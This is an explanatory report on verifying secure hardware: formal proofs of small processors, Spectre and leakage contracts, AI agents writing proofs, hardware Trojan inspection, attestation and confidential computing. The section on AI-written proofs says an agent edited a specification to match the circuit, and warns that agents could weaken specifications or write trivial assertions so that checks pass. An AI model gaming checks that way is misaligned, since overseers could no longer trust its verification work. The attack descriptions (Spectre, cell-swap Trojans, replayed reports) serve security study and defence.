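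Knox analysed each device as a single block and couldn't handle public-key signatures, which security keys use at every login. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presented Parfait, which splits the work into five levels, from the specification through two versions of the program and its machine instructions down to the circuit. Parfait's central theorem is that if each level reveals no more than the one above it, the circuit reveals no more than the specification.

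| Device | Framework | Specification (lines) | Hardware (lines) | Software (lines) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup | Knox | 32 | 2,670 | 190 | 3 h 37 min |
| Password hasher | Knox | 5 | 3,020 | 240 | 1 h 18 min |
| One-time-code token | Knox | 10 | 2,950 | 360 | 52 min |
| Password hasher on Ibex | Parfait | 30 | 13,500 | 1,000 | 6 min |
| Certificate signer on Ibex | Parfait | 40 | 13,500 | 2,300 | 80 h |

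The specifications leave out the definitions of standard cryptographic functions. The Knox times don't include an extra check for power failures, and the two teams used different computers. An outsider can learn what the certificate signer does by reading its 40-line specification and about 100 lines describing how to communicate with it, instead of nearly 16,000 lines of implementation. Once the Ibex version worked, moving the applications to another small processor took two hours and ten lines of new proof.

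The outsider still has to trust the proof tools, including a logic solver and two compilers, and a written argument that links the machine-checked parts. Parfait also made two changes to Ibex, including a simpler description of its multiplier, so the verified processor is not exactly the one in OpenTitan. The signer makes 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices, mostly because the verified compiler produces slower code. Knox and Parfait both exclude physical attacks, including measurements of power use and electromagnetic radiation, so neither guarantee would cover a leak like the YubiKey's. Knox also couldn't describe a device with a true random number generator, which many commercial modules contain. Zhao (2024) extended Knox's definition to include such devices.

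### Spectre and the missing part of the specification

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on most fast processors then in use. These processors predict which way a program will branch and start running the instructions on that path before the prediction is checked. If it is wrong, they undo the results. But data they fetched along the way can remain in the cache, a small store of recently used memory, which makes later reads of that data faster.

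Suppose a program checks that a number is within the length of a list before using it to look up an item. An attacker first supplies many valid numbers, so that the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. He then supplies a number that points far outside the list, to a secret. Before the check finishes, the processor fetches the secret and uses it to compute a second address, which it also reads. The attacker can then time his own reads to find out which address that was, and so learn the secret.

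Processors that leaked in this way were still following their instruction sets. An instruction set defines the results of instructions but usually not how long they take, so that manufacturers are free to build faster chips. Even a perfect proof that a circuit matches its instruction set therefore can't rule out Spectre. Ploix and colleagues report that VeriCHERI, a separate method that checks security properties directly on the RTL, found a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex. The comparison with the Sail specification could not have found this leak, which in principle would let an attacker learn a little about any word in memory.

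A leakage contract fills this gap by extending the instruction set with a list of what a running program may reveal. Under a typical contract, an attacker may learn which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it uses. Programmers can then make sure that secrets affect neither, while hardware designers must show that the chip reveals nothing more. Formally, let C(p, x) be what the contract allows an attacker to see when program p runs from starting state x, and let H(p, x) be what the attacker can measure on the real hardware. For any program p and any two starting states x and y that differ only in their secrets, if C(p, x) = C(p, y), then H(p, x) = H(p, y) must also hold.

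Contracts matter because programmers already rely on informal ones. HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code, assumes that a processor reveals branches and addresses but not the numbers it multiplies. Athalye and colleagues point out in the Parfait paper that multiplication on the Arm Cortex-M3 takes longer for some numbers than for others. Code proved safe under HACL*'s assumption could therefore leak its secrets on that chip. A tool called LeaVe can check a contract against a processor's RTL, and its developers have used it on simple RISC-V processors, including versions of Ibex.

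A contract for a processor that guesses which instructions to run next can either forbid or permit leaks from wrong guesses. If it forbids them, the hardware designer has to prevent them, which usually slows the processor. If it permits them, every programmer with secrets to protect has to consider code that the program was never supposed to run. Parfait avoids contracts by checking one particular program on one particular circuit at every clock cycle. This suits a device with fixed software, but not a processor that must run programs written later. Kôika, a hardware language from MIT CSAIL, tracks timing cycle by cycle so that designers can prove protection from timing attacks one module at a time.

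### Proofs written by AI

These proofs take a lot of human labour, and AI systems have begun to do some of it. Suggesting invariants is a good task for them because the model checker rejects bad suggestions, so mistakes do little harm. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to suggest invariants for medium-sized open-source designs, using several prompting methods and repeated attempts. For 90% of the problems, at least one method led to a valid proof. Any single method would probably have a lower success rate. *CIll* uses a similar loop, in which the language model is given each counterexample to induction and revises its suggestion.

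AI systems also write long proofs for theorem provers. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents based on models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of a Rocq proof about a processor with several cores. The cores carry out instructions out of order for speed, and the theorem is that any behaviour a program can observe could also occur on a simpler, in-order machine. *CircuitProver* (2026) translates circuits into Lean so that agents can prove theorems about them, and saves successful strategies for later proofs.

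*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes the fastest reported project. Over five weeks, Hickey directed a group of AI agents that produced an application, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor. The processor went to tapeout on a manufacturing run shared by many small projects. No human wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey relied on Lean's kernel to reject invalid proofs and focused on the theorems' statements and the design. The project is also the hardest to assess, because this is Hickey's own account and a tapeout doesn't show that the finished chip works.

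A larger project verified software, but also tested a hardware specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code, against the official Sail model of RISC-V. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 lines of proof for each line of code. The Morello team took about two person-years to produce 54,500 lines, though the comparison is loose because AI systems may write longer proofs than people would. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did a good deal of work themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

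They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model. Chip designers treat that model as the standard of correctness, so a processor that matched it would have had the same bug.

AI systems are therefore most useful where a kernel or a model checker can catch their mistakes, but specifications don't have this protection. In the multiprocessor project, an agent first specified that certain memory writes become visible only after earlier ones, although the circuit could make them visible sooner. The agent noticed the mismatch and changed the specification to allow it. That may well have been the right correction, but a careless agent could change a specification in the same way to permit a bug in the circuit. The researchers reviewed roughly 500 lines of generated definitions by hand.

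Benchmarks have begun to measure how well AI systems write specifications. *AssertLLM2* (2026) gives six language models a description of a design in ordinary language and has them write assertions for it. A model checker then tests whether the assertions hold for the correct design. The benchmark also generates versions with bugs. These matter because a language model could have every assertion proved by writing only trivial ones, which would hold for the buggy versions too.

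### How large a design can be proved?

Most full proofs of processor circuits cover small cores. Ibex has about 13,000 lines of RTL and a pipeline of two or three stages, depending on the configuration. The multiprocessor proof covers a much more complex design, and its theorem holds for any number of cores. But its designers built the hardware in a framework made for verification, which is easier than proving an existing commercial design correct. According to the Parfait paper, handling the fast processors that Intel and AMD sell would require new ideas.

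An AI accelerator is far larger than a core like Ibex. Nvidia says its Blackwell GPU, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. A core like Ibex needs about 100,000, so the GPU has very roughly two million times as many. That ratio overstates how much harder the proof is, because an accelerator contains many copies of the same units and a single theorem can cover every copy. Manufacturers can also prove that individual units, such as a multiplier, are correct without proving the whole chip.

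Other features of an accelerator make it harder to verify than its regular layout suggests. It mainly performs multiplication, the part of CHERIoT-Ibex that Ploix and colleagues left unproved, although they expect specialised methods will work for it. Its repeated circuits share memory and communication links, where errors can depend on the order in which thousands of events happen. A full specification would also have to state what one user's work is allowed to reveal to another.

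The guarantee processor that flexHEG would place beside an AI accelerator could be about as small as Ibex, and so small enough to verify with existing methods. A proof about this processor would not cover the accelerator, so the designers would still need to show that the accelerator can't mislead or bypass it.

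## How can a buyer check that a chip was made as designed?

A proof about a chip's design can't rule out that the factory added a circuit that leaks the key, so a buyer has to examine the chip itself. According to Bunnie Studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, device makers usually check only the lettering and finish of a chip's package. If a counterfeiter gets those right, the device makers find out only when their finished products fail.

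### What a hardware Trojan can do

A hardware Trojan could leak a cryptographic key, give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system, or make a chip wear out early. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researcher Steffen Becker gives the extreme example of an attacker shutting down parts of a telephone network at the push of a button.

A malicious change to a chip can be tiny. Designers build a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as turning a 1 into a 0. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) altered layouts of the Ibex processor core. In a layout for a 28-nanometre process, swapping two cells was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. (The figure in nanometres names a generation of manufacturing, or node,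 and smaller numbers mean more tightly packed circuits.) The researchers tested the altered layouts only in simulation, not in manufactured chips.

A Trojan this crude would become apparent as soon as a program succeeded in doing something forbidden. An attacker could make it activate only on a rare trigger, but this would take many more cells and leave more for an inspector to find. Changes to dopants are even harder to see than the crude Trojan, because they alter a transistor's behaviour without altering its shape.

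Dorschel and colleagues think there is no practical defence against a factory that is free to change anything. They therefore assume a weaker attacker, who can only replace cells with others from the same library. The attacker could be a single employee with access to the layout files, or an outsider who intercepts the files on the way to the factory.

### Electrical testing

There are four main ways to examine a finished chip. Electrical testing and infrared imaging are cheap enough for routine use, while X-ray imaging and electron microscopy need specialist laboratories.

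| Check | Finest detail | Equipment | Does the chip survive? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical testing | Logic between registers, with no image | Test machine and the maker's test patterns | Yes | Trojans that recognise a test or wait for a rare trigger |
| Infrared imaging | About 1,000 nm | Infrared camera, microscope and lamps | Yes | Single transistors and the upper wiring |
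| X-ray ptychography | Nanometres | Particle accelerator | Yes | Anything outside the small volume scanned |
| Electron microscopy | Nanometres | Electron microscope, grinding and etching tools | No | Dopant changes, cells that look alike, and Trojans in other chips |

Factories already test almost every chip for defects, usually with a scan chain, which is an extra path that links the chip's registers in a line. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into the registers, lets the chip run and shifts the result out. With enough patterns, the tester can work out the logic between the registers. Buyers can rarely do the same, because makers keep the patterns secret. Makers also often disable the chain after testing, since an attacker could use it to read out everything the chip stores.

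Even with full access, a buyer would rely on the chip to test itself. A malicious chip can detect a test and behave as designed until it ends. Tests are also unlikely to include a rare input that triggers the malicious behaviour.

A buyer who has the chip's RTL can try other experiments. Bunnie Studios suggests feeding random inputs to both the chip and a simulation of it, and looking for differences. The buyer could also run part of the chip faster and faster until it fails. An added circuit puts an extra load on the wires it touches, so an altered chip might fail at an unexpected speed or in an unexpected place. Huang says such experiments limit what an attacker can do unnoticed but can't guarantee that a chip has no back door.

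Some researchers would check a chip's answers instead of its construction. CPS-VO's *verifiable computation* describes a project to build chips that supply a proof of correctness with every computation. The proofs would expose wrong answers, but they wouldn't expose a chip that computes correctly while leaking its key.

### Infrared imaging

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1,000 nanometres. Huang's technique, IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ), uses infrared light to photograph the circuits through the back of a chip while the chip is on a circuit board. NLnet (2024), a foundation that supports the work, describes the aim as a hardware counterpart to checking the digital signature on a software package.

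Huang first presented IRIS in March 2023 and spent the next year automating it. His machine, an infrared microscope camera mounted on an open-source robot, can photograph a whole chip in minutes. He expects most people to use a cheaper setup that is harder to use, and to compare their pictures with reference images from machines like his.

The wavelength of the light limits how much detail IRIS can show. On a 130-nanometre chip, IRIS has a reasonable chance of counting every logic gate. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate can be only a few pixels across, and IRIS can at best rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit. The 22-nanometre chip in Huang's comparison had a rough back, and polishing it would have made the picture sharper.

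IRIS is more useful when combined with a scan chain. A Trojan can evade the scan only with extra gates that detect the test and compute the correct outputs, and IRIS limits how many extra gates there can be. The scan also checks the wiring between gates, which IRIS can't show. For example, if evading the test would take 200 extra gates and the image shows there is room for at most 50, the buyer can rule out that kind of Trojan. Real limits are less certain, and Huang was still looking for a mathematical way to calculate how much logic an attacker could hide from a given test.

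### X-rays and electron microscopes

X-ray ptychography makes a detailed three-dimensional image of a chip, including its wiring, without damaging it. Huang reports that only a handful of physics laboratories can do it, and that imaging "20 cubic microns" takes about three hours. Even if that figure means a cube with sides of 20 microns, covering one square millimetre of a chip would take 2,500 scans, or more than ten months of continuous scanning, whereas IRIS covers the same area in seconds.

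Electron microscopy is the more realistic way to see fine detail, but it destroys the chip. The best public test of this method is a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and other institutions. They used four real chips, built at 28, 40, 65 and 90 nanometres, and the layout for each. Since they couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, one of them made 40 small changes to the layouts instead. The others then had to find every difference between the chips and their layouts, without knowing what to look for or where.

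The team ground and etched the chips from the back and took several thousand images of the lowest layers. Software then compared more than 1.5 million standard cells with the layouts. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. There were about 500 false alarms, roughly one for every 3,000 cells, and someone has to check each by hand. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images with a new method. Their results cover 24 of the changes, in which one standard cell had replaced another, six at each node.

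| Node | Found by 2023 method | False alarms | Found by 2026 method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, the small vertical plugs that connect a chip's layers. It combines 50 images of each type of cell into a clean reference pattern, then checks whether a cell on the chip matches another type better than the one in the layout. It performed poorly at 65 nanometres because bright flaws in the images looked like vias. The older method, which compares the whole appearance of a cell, worked better on these images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

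### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues found that some cells with different functions have the same pattern of vias, so cleaner and sharper images would not be enough to solve the problem at 28 nanometres, although Puschner's team had thought they might be. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs of such cells, the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, although its closest pair was nearly identical. Most of the closest pairs at 28 nanometres consist of a cell and its logical opposite, such as an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Both Ibex Trojans used swaps of this kind.

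The successful detections in the table are therefore less reassuring than they look. Puschner's team didn't choose its swaps to be as hard to see as possible, whereas a real attacker could replace a cell with one that looks identical. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front wouldn't help much, because the contacts of such cells are in the same places. Microscopes that reveal dopants could distinguish some of these pairs, but examining a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

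Designers can avoid look-alike cells before manufacture with little effect on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five pairs that look identical at 28 nanometres. The resulting processor was 0.013% larger, used 0.022% more power and had 0.047% worse timing. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

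They also recommend protecting the layout files with authentication, access controls and a record of every change. These measures cost far less than microscopy and could stop a swapped layout from being made into a chip.

### How many chips must a buyer destroy?

Since electron microscopy destroys the chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample and use the rest. Suppose that an attacker has altered 1% of a very large batch, and that the inspection always recognises an altered chip. If the buyer inspects 300 random chips, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the buyer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

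Sampling works badly against an attacker who targets a specific victim. If the attacker alters one chip in a batch of 100,000, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer would have to destroy 95,000 chips in testing.

An attacker who edits a mask changes every chip made with it, so destroying and inspecting one chip is enough to catch him if the inspector can see the change. But if the change relies on two cells that look identical, the altered chips will look normal however many the buyer examines.

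Checks that leave the chip intact avoid the sampling problem, since each owner can examine the chip they will use. Such checks can also discourage attacks on other people. Huang argues that if inspection equipment costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and more than a handful of owners use it, an attacker risks losing an expensive capability before benefiting from it. Buterin's call for public inspection depends on such equipment becoming cheap.

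### Designs made for inspection

The Baochip-1x, Huang's 22-nanometre security chip, is an attempt to make this kind of checking practical. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* reports that it is described as the first production-qualified chip designed to be verified without damage. Vedhathiri's *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip* reports that the hacker conference DEF CON 34 used the chip in its electronic badges, of which around 30,000 were planned.

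An owner can check whether the chip contains hidden memory. Many devices clear or measure all their memory when they start, so that no foreign code can survive. This fails if the chip has memory that the software doesn't know about. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (Bunnie Studios, 2026) explains that a few extra kilobytes would not change the size of a chip like the one it discusses, and that normal variation between chips would mask the extra power used. The memory could also stay switched off until it received a secret sequence of words, so a software search would have practically no chance of finding it.

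An infrared image makes such memory easy to find. Even the smallest memory block is much larger than the finest detail a home setup can see, so the owner can count the blocks and compare the number with the published source code. On the Baochip-1x, the numbers match. The image also shows the circuits that drive each column of a block, so the owner can tell how many bits wide the block is.

Individual rows of memory are too small to see in infrared. A factory insider who could redesign a memory block might be able to add one row without leaving a visible trace, and Huang calls the chance of catching this with infrared a coin toss. The extra row might hold a copy of a cryptographic key, but the attacker would also need to hide the logic that used it. With infrared inspection, an attacker could hide at most a few dozen bytes of memory, rather than several kilobytes.

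Commercial chips often contain spare gates, which let engineers fix a bug by changing only the wiring. An attacker could use these gates without adding any cells. Designers can also help inspectors by connecting the spare gates to the scan chain, so that a test will show when one is missing.

Open manufacturing kits would give inspectors the factory's cell library, so they could work out from the drawings which cells look alike before anyone made or destroyed a chip. The existing open kits are for older processes, where infrared also works best, but these processes need more silicon for the same circuit. Bunnie Studios imagines a security chip that costs $5 on a modern process and $200 on an old one, and predicts that few customers would pay 40 times as much for a layout they could audit. Charitable funding might pay for work that the market won't. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M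 In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* describes Vensa, a project Buterin is backing, as a philanthropic organisation for open silicon in security-critical uses.

### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip a fingerprint based on random variations in manufacturing. For example, a chip might contain many pairs of wires that are identical in the design. Tiny differences in the silicon make a signal travel slightly faster along one wire of each pair, and which wire is faster varies from chip to chip. The maker records the chip's responses to a set of inputs, called challenges, and the buyer later repeats some of them and compares the responses with the maker's record.

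A matching fingerprint is evidence that the buyer has the chip the maker recorded. A PUF can therefore reveal a swap during delivery, but it can't show that the factory followed the design, because a chip with a Trojan has a fingerprint too. A PUF would be more useful alongside a check that leaves the chip intact. An inspector could photograph a chip, record its fingerprint and send the chip on, and the buyer could confirm that the same one had arrived. Huang notes that chip makers usually use PUFs to stop people tampering with or repairing their devices, rather than to help owners verify them.

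### What about AI chips?

Flagship AI chips use far more advanced processes than any chip in these inspection studies. Dorschel and colleagues found that cells looked more alike on average at 28 nanometres than at the three older nodes, and they expect the trend to continue as circuits shrink. They did not test this prediction on a more advanced process. They also studied only one library at each node, so the difference between nodes could partly reflect the choice of library.

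The number of cells is also a problem. If the 208 billion transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell formed 20 billion cells, the false-alarm rate from the 2023 study would produce nearly seven million false alarms for people to check on a single chip. The inspection would also destroy the chip.

Infrared imaging doesn't work through the back of chips made with some of the newest processes, because they deliver power through metal there, which blocks the light. Huang said that, apart from X-ray ptychography, he couldn't think of any reliable way to check that the most advanced chips had been built correctly. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues that a verifiable chip supply chain is within reach because researchers already have parts of it. This is plausible for a small chip made on an older process, but the evidence from these inspection methods doesn't extend to a large AI accelerator.

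Open chip designs have reached advanced manufacturing processes sooner than inspection methods have. The Quantum Insider's *GlobalPlatform Launches Pavona* (2026) reports that Pavona, an open-source collection of security designs, includes two roots of trust that have gone to tapeout on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Outsiders can look for mistakes in an open design, but at 3 nanometres they would have great difficulty checking whether the factory had followed it.

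Huang would instead put the most important secrets on a separate chip, made on an older process that people can inspect. He thinks such a chip could plug into a modern computer and encrypt data at around 10 gigabits a second. A flexHEG guarantee processor could be built the same way if it were a separate chip. The buyer could then inspect the chip that holds the keys and signs the claims, but would have no practical way to check the accelerator that does the AI work.

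## How does a device prove what it is running?

A device proves what it is running by recording each program it loads and signing the record with a key that only its chip holds. A buyer who has inspected a chip and found it sound still needs this evidence, because someone can change the software on it at any time.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a server rented from a cloud company, but only if the server is running an approved analysis program. The hospital is the Verifier and the cloud company is the Prover.

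At the factory, the maker permanently stores a random secret in the chip's root of trust. The root of trust derives a private key from the secret and never releases either. The maker then signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.

When the server starts, the root of trust runs first, from read-only memory that no update can alter. It hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and stores the result before letting the bootloader run. The bootloader then hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the analysis program. Engineers call this procedure measured boot and each hash a measurement.

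The chip usually keeps the measurements in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If the register holds M and the next program is P, its new value is

M′ = H(M, H(P))

where H is the hash function. The register returns to 0 only when the whole machine restarts, so its final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. A malicious operating system could lie about anything that happened after it started. But the bootloader would already have recorded its hash, and finding further inputs that bring the register back to the expected value is practically impossible.

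Measured boot records bad software without stopping it. Many devices also use secure boot, which starts a program only if it has an approved signature.

Some roots of trust also tie the signing key to the software. Caliptra does this with a method called DICE (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). In simplified form, the chip computes a new key K = F(S, H(P)), where S is its secret, P is the firmware and F is a function that nobody can reverse. If the firmware is altered, the chip computes a different key, which doesn't match the certificate for the approved firmware's key.

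The hospital now sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce. The root of trust puts the nonce and the measurements in a report and signs it. A simplified report might look like this, with hashes cut to four characters (real ones often have 64 or 96).

| Entry | Value in the report | What the hospital compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | No. 0417 | The maker's certificate for that chip |
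| Bootloader | 3f9a | The maker's published hash |
| Operating system | b207 | The hash of the approved version |
| Analysis program | 51ce | The hash of the approved version |
| Debug access | Off | Off |
| Nonce | 882640 | The number the hospital has just sent |
| Session key | 7d41 | Nothing; the hospital encrypts the records with it |

If the signature is valid and every entry matches, the hospital encrypts the records with the session key. The approved software created this key and keeps the private half, so no other machine can read the records.

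### A replayed answer and an honest report of bad software

Suppose the cloud company runs the approved software on Monday and saves the report. On Tuesday it installs a program that copies patient records, and when the hospital asks for a new report, the company sends Monday's. The signature is genuine and all the hashes match. The hospital can detect the fraud only from the nonce, because the number it sent on Tuesday was 105339 and the report contains 882640. The company can't change the number in the report without invalidating the signature.

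A nonce shows that an answer is fresh, but not which machine gave it. The company could pass Tuesday's challenge to an honest server in another room and return that server's report. The session key protects the hospital's records from this trick, since only the honest server could decrypt them. The key gives less protection to a Verifier who sends no secrets and only wants to know what a particular machine is doing.

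A report can also be accurate even though the software it describes is unsafe. An AMD security bulletin described a flaw, found by Google researchers, that could let an attacker load malicious microcode and remove the protection from a customer's confidential workload. A server with this flaw could have sent a correct report listing the versions AMD had shipped. AMD's fix included a way for customers to confirm through attestation that the server had the update. A Verifier therefore has to keep its list of acceptable versions current and reject versions found to be unsafe, even if it accepted them before.

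Even good software can be compromised after the chip has measured it. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the analysis program while it is running, the measurement taken at startup stays the same.

### Whom the Verifier still has to trust

The hospital has to trust the chip's maker most of all. A dishonest maker could certify a key that it kept on an ordinary computer, and software on that computer could then imitate a genuine chip perfectly. The hospital also has to trust that the foundry built the root of trust as designed, and that nobody who handled the secret kept a copy.

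The verifier must also trust whoever supplies the expected hashes. If the software is closed, a matching hash shows only that the server runs what the supplier approved. If the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, outsiders can read the code and compute the hash themselves.

Public records of approved software make it harder for a supplier to give one customer a special version. Microsoft has built an unchangeable ledger, Code Transparency Services, for tracing where Azure's firmware came from. Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense propose recording each software package separately, according to CHIPS Alliance. Their method hashes the packages in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash covers them all. A Verifier could use about ten hashes to confirm that one package belongs to a set of 1,000,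 without seeing the other 999.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Open roots of trust let outsiders examine the part of the chip that does the measuring and signing. OpenTitan, an open root of trust, has two finished designs. Earl Grey is a separate chip made by Nuvoton, and Darjeeling is a block that goes inside a larger server chip. According to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow*, the first computers with Earl Grey were the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version. Google said in March 2026 that it expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centres later that year. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026) confirms that Darjeeling is also in commercial devices but does not name them.

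Anyone may make a chip from OpenTitan's published RTL, but some of the evidence about the design is not public. lowRISC reserves the full verification reports for paying members, and higher-tier members also get the documents for integration and Common Criteria certification. The proofs about the Ibex core don't cover the rest of the chip.

A new owner can also take control of an OpenTitan chip from the previous one and decide which updates to install, without needing the maker to sign them. This helps a Verifier who distrusts the maker, but a report from a genuine chip may then describe software that the maker has never seen.

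Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* reports that the institute attacked the chip with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements, but doesn't list the weaknesses the institute found. Much of the test equipment's software is open, so other laboratories can repeat the experiments.

lowRISC and its partners are already designing successors. OpenTitan (2026) announced Earl Grey 2, which will offer CHERI memory protection and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. A smaller design for wearable devices, Peppermint, should be fully verified in the first half of 2027, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026).

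Caliptra is always a block inside a larger chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a storage controller. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can contribute, but the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. The specification, RTL and firmware are public. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, says the project also publishes its tests and their coverage, and hires outside firms to prove properties of the design.

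Caliptra is small compared with the chips around it, but it has far more logic gates than the small devices that researchers have proved correct from end to end. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 gates in the complete block, about 62% of them for cryptography. At roughly four transistors a gate, and leaving out memory, that is about 0.003% of the transistors in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU.

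AMD lists Caliptra among the features of its EPYC 9006 server processors, the 2026 generation known as Venice. Some models will not arrive until the second half of 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, according to the project's CHIPS Alliance specification. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* reports that the chip designer Rambus sells a security block that works alongside an unmodified Caliptra core.

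Open code also lets critics look for specific problems. Caspia Technologies (2026) said that its analysis tool found 10 critical problems and more than 50 high-priority ones in Caliptra's RTL. Caspia sells the tool and gave details of only one type of problem, so these counts are weak evidence about Caliptra's security.

### Confidential computing

An ordinary cloud company can read everything in its customers' running programs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and letting the customer check it by attestation.

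In AMD's version, SEV, each customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) has its own encryption key. A small security processor on the chip holds the keys, and the main processor encrypts data on its way to memory. The cloud company's hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can read only encrypted data. AMD later extended SEV to encrypt the processor's registers, then added SEV-SNP, which provides attestation and protects memory against changes by the hypervisor. Intel's TDX also protects whole virtual machines, while its older SGX protects parts of a program.

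An SEV-SNP report covers the processor, its firmware and the virtual machine's contents at launch. If the virtual machine later loads an AI model from disk, the report doesn't cover the model unless the software adds a measurement of it. The customer has to extend the chain of measurements to everything they need to verify.

An AI workload also needs protection on the GPU. Nvidia introduced this protection with its H100, which encrypts the data that passes between the GPU and the protected virtual machine. The GPU uses its own certified key to sign a report on its identity, firmware and security settings. Software in the virtual machine normally checks this report before sending any data. The report doesn't cover which AI model is running or how much computation the GPU has done. To learn those things, a Verifier has to rely on measured software in the virtual machine, or on the workload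 certificates that some governance proposals would add.

Confidential computing can have little effect on speed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that it slowed language models by less than 7% on most typical queries, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from moving encrypted data between the CPU and GPU. Training across thousands of GPUs involves much more communication, so these figures may not apply to it.

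Newer systems extend protection to whole racks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts traffic among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it also provides attestation. A Verifier needs to confirm that all the parts belong to the same rack, because an operator might substitute a component or relay an attestation report from a component elsewhere. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both Nvidia engineers, list confirming this as an open problem.

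Google has taken a similar step with its own AI chips, called TPUs. The TPU 8tx uses AMD processors as hosts, and AMD describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). The host checks each TPU's identity and settings before giving it access to protected memory. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished, and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. This makes it hard for outsiders to assess Google's claim that the protection barely slows the system.

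### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Devices can check attestation reports for their users, most of whom will never read one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to run AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promised that the servers would use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, and that even its own staff would have no way to see it.

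To let outsiders test the promise, Apple committed to publishing the software image of every production version and listing its measurements in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Before sending a request, the iPhone checks that a server's attested measurements appear in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. If Apple installed a version that kept users' data, it would have to list that version in the log, where researchers could see it, or iPhones would not send requests to the server.

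Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. It released a virtual machine in which researchers can run the server software, along with source code for some components. For the other components, researchers have to study compiled programs, which takes much more work than reading source code.

Apple still designs the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers. It says it photographs server components at high resolution before sealing the machines, and that an observer from outside the company monitors a later check at the data centre. The service offers unusually good evidence about its software, but users have to rely mostly on Apple, and partly on this observer, for the condition of the hardware.

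### Attacks by someone in the room

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to the connection between processor and memory could defeat the trusted execution environments (TEEs) on widely used server processors.

- Battering RAM exposed data protected by Intel's SGX and allowed a tampered virtual machine to pass AMD's attestation.
- WireTap recovered an SGX attestation key, with which an attacker could sign false reports.
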